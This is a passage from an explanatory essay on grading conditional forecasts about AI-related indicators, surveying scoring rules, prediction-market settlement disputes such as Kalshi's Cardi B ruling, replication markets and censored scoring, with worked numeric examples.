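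Rewarding people for predicting good forecasters' judgments therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting actual outcomes. But the questions were about near-term quantities with published past data, which gave forecasters a shared starting point. They would have no such starting point for an if-then forecast about an unprecedented danger.

A second study, by Karger and colleagues, used questions that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated US Covid deaths with no new policy and under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the ranking agrees with later research. But the teams thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak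 evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

The questions about total deaths did resolve, and the forecasts were far too low. The teams' combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the count passed 300,000 before October. Someone who correctly forecast 379,000 would probably have won a smaller prize than someone who forecast 280,000.

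Ana's and Ben's scores depend heavily on who is on the panel, because they measure how close each forecast is to that particular group's reading of the evidence. If the panel's median is 0.75, Ana's squared distance from it is 0.0025 and Ben's is 0.04. If the panelists share Ben's worries and their median is 0.95, Ana's squared distance is 0.0625 and Ben's is zero.

### A market that settles on its own last report

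A median can leave out facts that only a few people know. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that collects such facts without ever observing the outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, such as 2%, so nobody knows who will be last.
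3. The last report stands in for the outcome.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the report before theirs, judged by the last one.

The payment uses the log score:

last × ln(new / old) + (1 − last) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Suppose the market is at 0.5. Ana moves it to 0.7, Ben then moves it to 0.95, and it ends at 0.75. Ana earns 0.12 and Ben loses 0.22, even though nobody has seen whether harm follows a finding.

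Forecasters might try to mislead those who report after them. The flat fee ensures that several others always report after a scored forecaster and before the process ends, and their information should outweigh a false report.

Honesty depends on the assumption that the forecasters' pieces of evidence are independent given the true outcome. If you already knew whether harm would follow, you would learn nothing about one forecaster's evidence from another's. Forecasters who all rely on the same flawed report violate this assumption, because the flaw pushes them in the same direction. The proof also assumes that everyone reasons perfectly and starts from the same prior beliefs. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. Everyone could instead repeat the same number, but then nobody would improve on anyone else's forecast and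 they would all earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

If-then forecasts raise another difficulty. The design assumes an outcome that is real but hard to verify. By Lewis's result, no fact has a probability that always equals P(Y|X) as people learn more, and this can make honesty unprofitable. Suppose later forecasters will find out whether AI progress is fast or slow, which Ana considers equally likely:

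| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding comes | 36% | 4% |
| Chance of harm if it comes | 75% | 25% |

The finding has a 20% chance overall, and progress is fast in nine-tenths of the futures where it occurs. Ana's probability of harm given a finding is therefore 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. But the last forecaster will say 0.75 in half of all futures and 0.25 in the other half, so Ana expects the last report to average 0.5. To maximize her payment, she should say 0.5, although she believes 0.7.

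The problem disappears if what people learn later has no bearing on whether the condition will occur. Reciprocal scoring is less affected because both teams answer at the same time with similar information. The market is better suited to claims about an action's effects, if there is a fact about what those effects would be.

### Testing a few claims from a long list

Another approach, sampled resolution, checks some forecasts against real outcomes. Forecasters answer a long list of questions, and someone then tests a few, ideally chosen at random. The forecasters don't know which questions will count, so they have a reason to answer them all carefully.

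The largest trial concerned replication, which means repeating a study to see whether its result holds up. DARPA, the US defense research agency, wanted ratings for 3,000 claims from the social and behavioral sciences for its SCORE program. Other researchers would test only about 5% of them (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). People traded "Yes" and "No" shares in each claim. Under the rules in Gordon (2021), *Estimating credibility of science claims*, if researchers repeated the study, a Yes share was worth one point if the result held up, and a No share was worth one point if it failed. If nobody repeated the study, both shares were worth nothing.

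As with the Iowa contracts, traders lost their stakes if the condition failed, but this didn't have to distort the price. If a claim has a 3% chance of being tested and a 60% chance of holding up, a Yes share is worth 0.018 points on average and a No share 0.012. The low chance of a test shrinks both values by the same factor, so at a price of 60%, both shares still return the same average amount per point invested. Traders also lost any points they hadn't invested by the end of a round, so they had a reason to invest them all. But they had an incentive to concentrate on claims they thought researchers were more likely to test.

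Traders had to wait for the replications, but the project also ran surveys and paid prizes for them after each monthly round. It used a method called surrogate scoring. As Gordon and colleagues describe it, the scorer builds a provisional answer to each question from other people's forecasts, estimates how often such answers are wrong, and corrects the scores accordingly. Suppose the provisional answers are wrong 20% of the time in both directions. When the provisional answer is yes, the corrected score is

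(0.8 × score if yes − 0.2 × score if no) / 0.6

and when it is no, the two scores change places. A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if the truth is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Its corrected score is −0.043 when the provisional answer is yes and 0.623 when it is no. If the truth is yes, the average is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which is the Brier score the forecast deserved. But the scorer has to estimate the 20% from the forecasts themselves. If most people make the same mistake, the provisional answers can look more reliable than they are.

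*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the SCORE forecasts with 37 replications. One project used markets and surveys and classified 73% of the replications correctly. Another used structured group discussions and classified 68% correctly. With so few replications, the margin of error on each figure is about 15 percentage points. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and results. They concluded that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

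Real tests can also expose errors that forecasters share. Gordon analyzed 103 earlier replications and found that forecasts were about ten percentage points too optimistic on average. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded that optimism if both teams had shared it.

When someone chooses at random which questions to test, a forecaster's record on those questions fairly indicates how they would have done on the rest. Suppose Ana makes 200 forecasts of the form "if experts attack this model's safeguards for a week, they will break them". A laboratory draws ten at random and carries out the attacks. Her average Brier score on those ten is an unbiased estimate of the average she would have scored on all 200, including the 190 whose condition never occurred.

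This approach and the random-choice repair for decision markets both require someone who can bring about the condition. Researchers can decide which studies to repeat, and in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to help them choose. But nobody can make an evaluator find a dangerous capability. The conditions that occur on their own are a poor sample because they tend to be the likely ones, and a forecaster may be better at judging what follows from likely events than from unlikely ones.

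### Checking whether the numbers fit together

A grader can make one check using only the forecaster's own numbers. By the definition of conditional probability, they must satisfy

P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(X and Y)

Ana's three probabilities are consistent, since 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Another forecaster, Emil, also gives the finding a probability of 0.2 and harm a probability of 0.7 if the finding occurs, but when asked separately, he puts the chance of both at 0.05. At least one of his three numbers must be wrong, and the grader can tell him so the same day.

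If Emil will bet at his own prices, an opponent can build a Dutch book against him, like the one against Ana when she overpriced a called-off bet. The opponent buys a ticket on "finding and harm" from him for 0.05, then sells him a called-off bet on harm for 0.70 and seven-tenths of a ticket on the finding for 0.14. This leaves the opponent with 0.79. Whatever happens, the opponent pays out a net 0.70 and keeps 0.09, the gap between the 0.14 that Emil's first two numbers imply and the 0.05 he gave. The check doesn't show which number is wrong, since Emil could fix the problem by lowering 0.7 to 0.25 or by raising 0.05 to 0.14. Ben's and Ana's numbers both pass, so the check can't help a grader choose between 0.95 and 0.7.

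A forecaster's consistency may still be evidence of its skill. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked AI language models sets of related questions, one at a time, and measured how much an opponent could be certain of winning by betting against the answers. They then compared this with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. Models that kept closer to the conditional rule tended to forecast better. The correlation was 0.92 for questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 for questions written from news articles. Some simpler checks were much less useful. One tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. The size of the errors on that check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.60 on the platform questions, but −0.36 on the news questions.

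Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the conditional rule in 41% of cases on the platform questions and 66% on the news questions. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these failure rates are out of date.

A correlation of 0.92 is high, but it comes from comparing a limited set of forecasters, and part of it arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. It suggests that a forecaster who often breaks the rule is probably a poor one, but it can't show whether a particular forecast of 0.7 is right.

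Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to fit some of the other rules, which made the answers more consistent on those rules but didn't reliably improve their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. They didn't try this with the conditional rule. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. By contrast, training a small language model on questions about real events has improved both its accuracy and the coherence of its long-range forecasts.

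Coherence also becomes less informative once forecasters enforce it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes an AI tool that jointly forecasts an outcome with and without a condition so that the two answers are consistent. A grader therefore learns little from finding that they are consistent.

### A silver standard

Supporters of these methods don't claim that agreement is the same as accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and scores based on other people's judgments a "silver-standard" substitute. They advise caution with the substitute, but recommend it for questions that nobody can resolve for decades, or ever. Without it, those forecasts would have no score, and forecasters would have less reason to work hard on them.

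This is a good reply as long as the grader doesn't present a silver grade as a gold one. They also propose a way to test how reliable the silver grade is, called shadowing. Whenever an organizer asks a question that will take years to resolve, forecasters also predict another team's answer to it. The organizer can score that second prediction within days and later check whether the people who did well on it were also good at forecasting the real outcome.

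For a forecast like Ana's, that later check happens only if the evaluator publishes its finding. Otherwise the grader has to rely on how well the method worked for conditions that did occur. That is reasonable if those conditions were similar to the one that didn't, as they might be in a set of 20 forecasts about what happens when experts attack a model's safeguards. It is much less reasonable if the forecast concerns a catastrophe with no precedent.

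## How should an indicator that half-fires be graded?

An indicator sometimes falls just short of firing, or fires in a way nobody foresaw. The resolver then can't comfortably say whether the condition occurred, and may want to call it half met.

Four versions of this problem have come up on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade yes-or-no contracts for real money. Kalshi's staff rule on results, while Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a near miss on Kalshi in January 2026. Traders had bet on whether a White House press briefing would last more than 65 minutes, and the press secretary ended it after 64 minutes and 24 seconds.

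Events can also meet only some clauses of a condition. That same month, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". This was clearly an offensive, but it didn't seem intended to hold territory, so the market resolved No.

Sometimes the condition occurs around or after its deadline. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by February 28, 2026. Reports of his death appeared that day, but traders disagreed about whether the reports amounted to a "consensus of credible reporting" before the deadline.

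In other cases people can't agree on what the evidence shows. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that might have counted as one, and the voters who decide the market's outcome switched sides several times before settling on No.

Ana's condition would half-fire if the evaluator found a capability slightly weaker than the one she specified, found the full capability but didn't publish the finding, published it a month late, or published a finding that other experts rejected.

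### Ruling yes or no

The strict approach is to apply the criteria as written and void the forecast after a near miss. If the condition required a benchmark score of 80%, a score of 79% voids the forecast, even though the two scores mean much the same. The grader loses only information, because the forecaster's best report is still P(Y|X), with X exactly as written.

A strict ruling also counts any error about timing against the right forecast. If the finding comes a month late, the grader voids Ana's 0.7 but still scores her 0.2 for a finding by the deadline.

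A compound condition is harder to grade, because a strict ruling ignores the parts that were met. Counting those parts is a poor remedy, since the count depends on how the author divided the sentence, and the missing part may be the one that mattered. Kalshi's terms for football games abandoned late in regulation time suggest a better approach, which is to make separate forecasts that can be settled independently. If the first half was complete, bets on it settle on its actual result, whatever happens to bets on the whole game. Ana could give one forecast conditional on a finding by the named evaluator and another conditional on a finding by any of five evaluators. If only one of the other four published a finding, the grader would score the second forecast and void the first.

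Resolvers usually void a forecast when they can't tell whether its condition occurred. Voiding gives anyone who expects a bad score a reason to start a dispute, as N/A refunds did on Manifold. Giving one named resolver the final decision limits these disputes, although it can't establish what actually happened.

### Weighting the score

A panel could instead decide how far events met the condition, and the grader could count the forecast to that extent. Let w be the panel's figure, from 0 for "not at all" to 1 for "fully". Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the forecaster's report. The weighted Brier score is

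w × (q − Y)²

Write E[ ] for the average over all the futures that the forecaster considers possible. Since Y² is the same as Y, the expected score is

E[w] × q² − 2 × E[wY] × q + E[wY]

This is lowest when

q = E[wY] / E[w]

If w can only be 0 or 1, the formula becomes the ordinary P(Y|X), and the rule works like de Finetti's called-off bet. A weight of 0.3 is like refunding 70% of the stake and leaving the other 30% on the bet.

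The weighted rule is proper, but the number it rewards is no longer the one in the question. Suppose Ana sees a 20% chance of a full finding, with harm following 70% of the time, and another 20% chance of a partial finding, with harm following 15% of the time. The panel will give a partial finding a weight of 0.5. Her best report is

(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.52

Someone who reads Ana's 0.52 as the risk after a full finding will badly underestimate that risk. Ana also has to guess how much weight the panel will give partial findings, so her score depends partly on how well she understands the panel. She should report 0.59 if the weight is 0.25, and 0.46 if it is 0.75.

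### Who sets the weight

The derivation assumes that the forecaster's report can't affect the weight w. Suppose a panel reads the forecasts first and decides that anyone who said 0.9 or more must have had a full finding in mind. It gives those forecasts a weight of 0.2 for a partial finding and all others a weight of 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it expects a penalty of 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105. Reporting 0.9 instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate.

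The panel shouldn't know the outcome either. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a proper score stops being proper if the grader multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome. The best report moves toward whichever outcomes get more weight. Suppose the evaluator has published a partial finding and Ana puts the chance of harm at 0.15. If harm follows, people will look back on the finding as a clear warning, and the panel will give it a weight of 0.9. If nothing happens, the finding will look minor and get 0.3. Ana's best report is then

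(0.9 × 0.15) / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.35

which is more than twice what she believes. In the extreme case, a grader who counts near misses only when disaster follows gives everyone a reason to predict disaster. So the resolver should fix w without seeing the forecasts and before anyone knows the outcome.

Even a careful and independent panel can't make fractions work well for disputed evidence, because there w measures the panel's doubt about whether the condition occurred. Suppose the condition occurred in half of all disputed cases, and that harm follows 70% of the time when it occurs and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Harm then follows in 40% of the disputed cases. A forecaster who correctly gave a 70% chance of harm if the condition occurred will look overconfident in these cases, and giving each one half weight only halves the distortion in the score. It is better to wait for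 more evidence, or to void the forecast if none is likely to come.

### Kalshi's 26 cents

In February 2026, Kalshi settled a contract at a fraction of a dollar. Traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. Trading came to $47.3 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026). She appeared on stage, danced and mouthed the words, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing.

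Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduces the contract's terms. Under one clause, performing includes dancing, but another excludes, among other things, dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. More than half an hour after the show, people were still trading millions of dollars' worth of contracts. Kalshi then suspended the market and paid the last price before the pause, 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No.

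Kalshi's rulebook allows a contract to settle at its last price when the exchange can't determine whether events met the contract's criteria. If there is no last price, or if Kalshi considers that price unfair, a committee decides how to divide the money.

One holder of Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that regulates these exchanges. The trader had received $1,300, or 26 cents for each of 5,000 contracts, instead of $5,000, and wanted the other $3,700. A Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News that the rules were clear, since singing and dancing counted but dancing in the background did not, and that the doubt was about whether she sang. The two clauses can be read that way, but a contract that has to be interpreted this way isn't clear. According to the law firm Steptoe, the agency distanced itself from the dispute, noting that exchanges operate under their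 own rulebooks. Polymarket resolved its contract to Yes.

The last price, 26 cents, was the traders' estimate of what the contract would pay. If they all expected Kalshi to rule Yes or No, it meant a 26% chance of Yes, even if every one of them thought Cardi B had half performed. Nobody at Kalshi judged that she had 26% performed. That would have been a ruling of fractional truth, in which a judge decides how far events fit the description and the contract pays accordingly. Logicians have worked out how to bet on events that are true to a degree, and *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) credits Daniele Mundici with extending de Finetti's rules to them.

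For someone who bought a Yes contract at 60 cents, the possible settlements differ widely:

| Settlement | Payment |
|---|---|
| Yes | $1.00 |
| Refund | $0.60 |
| A judge rules that she half performed | $0.50 |
| Last price | $0.26 |
| No | $0 |

Settling at the last price also gives traders a reason to move it. Each extra cent would have been worth $50 to the holder who complained. If an if-then forecast used such a price as its weight, anyone with a stake in the forecast could change the weight by trading.

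A few weeks later, Kalshi paid the last price in a case where the event wasn't half true. The contract was on whether Khamenei would leave office, with a published exception for death. Many traders had expected a Yes, but after he was killed, Kalshi paid the last price from before his death. Breen reports that it also reimbursed traders' fees and net losses. Kalshi used the last price to avoid paying out on a death, so the price didn't measure how far he had left office.

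Steptoe advises exchanges to define key terms, name the deciding evidence and test contracts against odd cases before trading opens. This is sound advice for forecasters too, but it has limits. Kalshi had specified that a market on the Oscars' television audience would be decided by a figure from a major news source. The New York Times published one figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first, as its rules seemed to require, and so paid out on an incorrect figure. Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody can specify every possible state of the world beforehand.

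### A ladder of thresholds

Near misses are less of a problem if the forecaster names several thresholds in advance. Suppose a forecaster, Farah, thinks many programmers will lose their jobs once AI can do long software projects alone. She measures a project by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and sets thresholds at a working week (40 hours), a month (160 hours) and a year (2,000 hours), each with a deadline of the end of 2027. The outcome she forecasts is a fall of at least 10% in US employment of software developers during 2028.

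| Highest step AI reaches | Farah's probability | Probability of the fall in that case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| A week | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A month | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A year | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If AI reaches only the first step and employment doesn't fall, the grader scores the 0.1 in the second row, for a Brier score of 0.01, and voids the other three numbers in that column. The grader can also score how far Farah expected AI to get. She gave total probabilities of 0.7 for the week, 0.3 for the month and 0.1 for the year, which score 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. If she had named only the year-long threshold, the grader could score her forecast of the condition but not her forecast of employment.

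A panel asked to grade the year-long forecast in part would have no good way to choose the weight. AI has climbed one step of three, which suggests a third, but 40 hours is only 2% of 2,000. A weight of a third would give Farah a penalty of 0.36 / 3 = 0.12 for her 0.6, although she had expected only a 10% chance of the fall if AI got no further than a week. With the ladder, she can say in advance what a partial result would mean, so the panel doesn't have to guess at a weight.

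Her 0.6 is still untested. As with Dan's forecasts for different amounts of computing power, the result at a lower level is evidence about it only if she derived both numbers from one rule. The forecaster also has to set the steps before the results come in, and nobody may change them later. To compare forecasters, the grader should give them all the same steps. Otherwise, someone could inflate their score by adding steps that AI was certain to reach.

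A grader who cares most about the top step can safely give it more weight if each step's weight is a constant fixed beforehand. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) warns that some weightings make a score improper, and that even a proper weighted score can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasts. If Farah beats a rival on the week but loses on the year, the choice of weights could decide who wins.

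### When the answer is "not yet"

An indicator with a deadline at the end of 2030 may still not have fired by the end of 2026. The grader can't call that a miss, because four years remain, but two years without firing may already count against someone who expected it to fire early.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows how to grade a forecast of when an event will happen, even if it hasn't happened yet. The forecaster gives a probability that the event will have happened by each date. The grader scores the forecast against the time of the event or today, whichever is earlier, and combines all the probability after today into a single category, "not yet".

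They show that any strictly proper scoring rule, applied this way, rewards honest probabilities for every date before today but gives the same score however the forecaster spreads the remaining probability over later dates. The proof treats "the event time or today, whichever is earlier" as the uncertain quantity. A forecast with everything after today lumped together is a complete forecast of that quantity, so the ordinary guarantee for proper scores applies. The result also holds when the event may never happen, because "never" counts as "not yet".

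One such score adds up the Brier scores for each date so far. If F(s) is the stated probability that the event happens by date s, the total is

sum over dates s up to today of (F(s) − 1)² if the event has happened by s, or F(s)² if it hasn't

Suppose two more invented forecasters, Gus and Hana, made these forecasts at the start of 2025:

| Probability that the indicator fires by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
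|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hana | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

By the end of 2026, the indicator has not fired. Gus's total is 0.30² + 0.50² = 0.34, and Hana's is 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125. Hana is well ahead, although both gave the same probability for 2030. A grader who treated "not yet" as "never" would give each of them 0.60² = 0.36 for the 2030 forecast. That would penalize both for something that hasn't happened and wouldn't distinguish between them.

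Hana's lead at the end of 2026 is provisional. If the indicator fires in 2027, Gus's total over all six dates will be 1.05 and Hana's 1.49, so he will finish ahead. Taggart and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation of product failures. A forecaster who had more information but expected failures too late beat a less informed, unbiased one over the first six months, but lost over twelve. Because the winner can depend on when the count stops, the grader should fix the grading dates in advance.

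It is a mistake to wait and grade only the indicators that have fired, because this favors forecasters who expect everything early. Among AI forecasters, it would favor alarmists. The same simulation included one forecaster that had the best information and used it correctly, and another that had the same information but expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the 10,000 products had failed. On those alone, the biased forecaster's average penalty was 0.237 and the better one's was 0.315. Scoring every product against the earlier of its failure time and a six-month limit put them in the right order, with average penalties of 0.275 for the biased forecaster and 0.232 for the better one.

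The method has also worked on a real ladder of flood levels. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology forecasts when rivers will pass the levels for minor, moderate and major flooding. Taggart and colleagues, who all work there, compared two of its systems at eight places over 665 forecast times. In more than 81% of the forecasts, the river didn't reach even the minor level within the seven days covered. They could still rank the systems, and the same one did better at all three levels. Its average penalty was 3.29 hours against 3.74 for minor floods, but only 0.001 against 0.009 for major ones. As with years without a catastrophe, the absence of a major flood does little to help distinguish good forecasts from bad.

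Many people give a single date instead of a probability for each year. A grader can score that date if it is a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, a median of mid-2025 is already off by a year and a half, while medians of 2029 and 2035 both have no error so far. An average date, however, depends on how late the event would be if it came late, and the record up to today contains no information about that. Taggart, Loveday and Louis's *When will it happen?* (2025) included averages among the forecasts that graders could soundly score, but their 2026 paper proves that no method can soundly score averages in general.

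Dated probabilities also make lateness matter less. If Gus and Hana had continued their tables to 2032 and the indicator fired in January 2031, each would have one more date marked "not yet" than if it had fired a month earlier. The later dates would be scored the same either way.

This method scores the forecast of when the condition will occur. The forecast of what follows stays pending until the indicator fires, and then the grader can score it the same way. If Ana's finding comes and six months pass without harm, the grader can give her a provisional score for those months, provided she said how much of her 0.7 she assigned to them.

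## How can a score penalise conditions that were never likely to occur?

If forecasts are voided when their condition doesn't occur, a forecaster can avoid being graded, without penalty, by choosing a condition that almost certainly won't occur. The grader can respond by asking how likely the condition is and scoring the answer. Ana gave the evaluator's finding a 20% chance and Ben gave it 2%. A joint score includes these probabilities as well as their forecasts of harm.

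### Scoring the condition as well

The simplest joint score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the ending that occurred. Ana gave "finding and harm" a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the score splits into a part for the condition and a part for the outcome:

if X occurs: ln P(X) + the log score for P(Y|X)

if X does not occur: ln(1 − P(X)) + the log score for P(Y|not X)

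These are the joint scores for each ending, where higher is better:

| Ending | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | −1.97 | −3.96 |
| X without Y | −2.81 | −6.91 |
| Y without X | −2.53 | −2.32 |
| Neither | −0.33 | −0.13 |

No finding came and no harm followed. Ana gets ln 0.8 + ln 0.9, and Ben gets ln 0.98 + ln 0.9. Ben leads by 0.20, entirely because he rated the finding less likely than Ana did. Neither sum includes Ana's 0.7 or Ben's 0.95, so the joint score does not measure which of them better understood what a finding would lead to. If the finding had come and harm had followed, Ana would have led by 2.0, even though Ben's 0.95 would have been the better forecast of harm.

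Ben's lead is weak evidence even that he estimated the condition's probability better than Ana did. He gave a probability of 0.98 that the condition would not occur and Ana gave 0.8, so the outcome favors him by a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. It would take about 15 independent outcomes like this to favor him by 20 to 1.

A joint score discourages forecasters from misstating the chance that their condition will occur. Suppose a forecaster believes a finding has a 2% chance but says 20% to make the warning sound urgent. The exaggeration lowers their expected score by 0.15 points. Someone who believes 20% but says 2% expects to lose 0.30 points. A grader who only voids forecasts whose condition never occurs would penalise neither misstatement.

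But the joint score favours choosing an unlikely condition, because unlikely events are easy to forecast. An honest forecaster expects to lose 0.50 points on a condition with a 20% chance, 0.10 on one with a 2% chance and 0.008 on one with a 0.1% chance. People who write their own conditions could get nearly perfect scores by choosing absurd ones, much as they could under the material reading of "if".

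The grader can remove this advantage by comparing forecasters only on the same conditions. If everyone else also gave the finding a 2% chance, Ben's 2% forecast gains him nothing. If the others said 20%, he gains 0.20 points on them if there is no finding and loses 2.30 if there is one.

The Brier score doesn't split as neatly, but a grader can add the Brier score for the condition to the one for whichever forecast of the outcome applies. The total is still a proper score because a sum of proper scores is proper, as *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) points out. Ana's total is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and Ben's is 0.02² + 0.1² = 0.0104. But with either score, forecasters have as little incentive to be careful about P(Y|X) as they did under voiding, because that number still counts only if X occurs.

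### Conditional and censored scores

Statisticians face a similar choice when they care about only some of the possible results. A bank, for example, may mainly want to know how well a forecast describes large losses. In 2011 the economist Cees Diks and colleagues proposed two scores for such cases.

The conditional likelihood score ignores ordinary days. On a day with a large loss, it uses the probability of that particular loss given that the loss was large. The censored likelihood score also counts the probability that the forecast gave to a large loss of any size. On ordinary days it uses the probability of "no large loss", without asking what happened instead. Applied to an if-then forecast whose outcome happens whenever its condition does, the two scores are:

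| Score | X occurs | X does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | ln P(Y\|X) | No score |
| Censored likelihood | ln P(X) + ln P(Y\|X) | ln(1 − P(X)) |

Voiding is therefore a conditional score. The joint score is a censored score that also grades the forecast of what happens if the condition does not occur.

*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a conditional score ignores. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim will draw one ball, and he wins a car if it is silver. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's beliefs are closer to the truth overall, but Jim is right about the number of silver balls, which is all that matters to him. A conditional score rates them equally because it counts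 only silver draws, and both are certain that a silver ball is silver. The censored score keeps the chance of drawing silver and merges the other colors into "not silver". Jim's expected score is then −0.45, which is better than Pam's −0.52.

Censoring also makes better use of the data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 identifies the best test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, the one most likely to detect that the second is true for a given risk of false alarm. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that a test based on the censored likelihood is best in this sense when only part of the range matters. De Punder and colleagues extend the result to series of forecasts over time and show that the conditional likelihood has no such guarantee. They also discuss an earlier fix that adds a separate score for the probability of landing in the region of interest,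 which is the same step as asking Ana for her P(X).

For a pending indicator, a grader can put every later date into one "not yet" category, which is also a form of censoring. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) uses the same method for survival times.

Censored scores can favour the worse forecast when the record is short. In one simulation, *Forecaster's Dilemma* compared two forecasts on 100 observations from a distribution that produced extreme values fairly often. One forecast made extreme values too rare, and the other was closer to the truth. As the researchers restricted the comparison to more extreme values, the better forecast won less often and the worse one began to win some of the tests. Often none of the 100 observations was extreme enough to count, and then the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability automatically got the better score.

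The same thing can happen with AI indicators. Suppose each of a set of independent indicators has a 5% chance of firing. One forecaster correctly says 5%, and a complacent one says 0.1%. After ten indicators, there is a 60% chance that none has fired, which leaves the complacent forecaster ahead. After 60, the chance that none has fired is below 5%, and a single firing puts the complacent forecaster behind. If a grader has only a handful of indicators and none has fired, the complacent forecaster's lead is weak evidence of better forecasting.

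### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually makes the opposite mistake and looks at forecasts only after a disaster. In April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court later convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists won their appeal, and the Supreme Court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, journalists attributed special foresight to the economists who had predicted it.

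*Forecaster's Dilemma* shows how misleading this can be. Its simulation covers 10,000 cases and three forecasters. One knows everything that anyone could know in advance. Another knows only the long-run average. The third, called the extremist, takes the best forecast and adds 2.5, which is far too much for a quantity that usually lies between −2 and 2. These are their average squared errors, where lower is better:

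| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Best available knowledge | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average only | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best record on the extreme results. The censored likelihood score ranks the three forecasters correctly while still concentrating on extremes. The distortion also depends on how predictable the events are. If forecasters can foresee most of what is coming, the best one scores best even on the extreme cases, but few people would say AI catastrophes are that predictable.

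*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the incentive for a doomsayer. Someone who predicts a financial crisis every year attracts no criticism while the economy does well, and gets television interviews and book sales when a crisis finally comes.

Voiding also leaves cases out, but it selects them by whether the condition occurred, not by the outcome, so Ana's best report is still 0.7. If a grader scored her only when harm occurred, her best report would be 1, whatever she believed.

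However, the dilemma applies to her forecast of the condition. If graders check P(X) only for indicators that fired, forecasters get the best score by saying that every indicator is certain to fire. A joint score avoids this only if the grader also scores the indicators that did not fire.

### How much would the indicator teach anyone?

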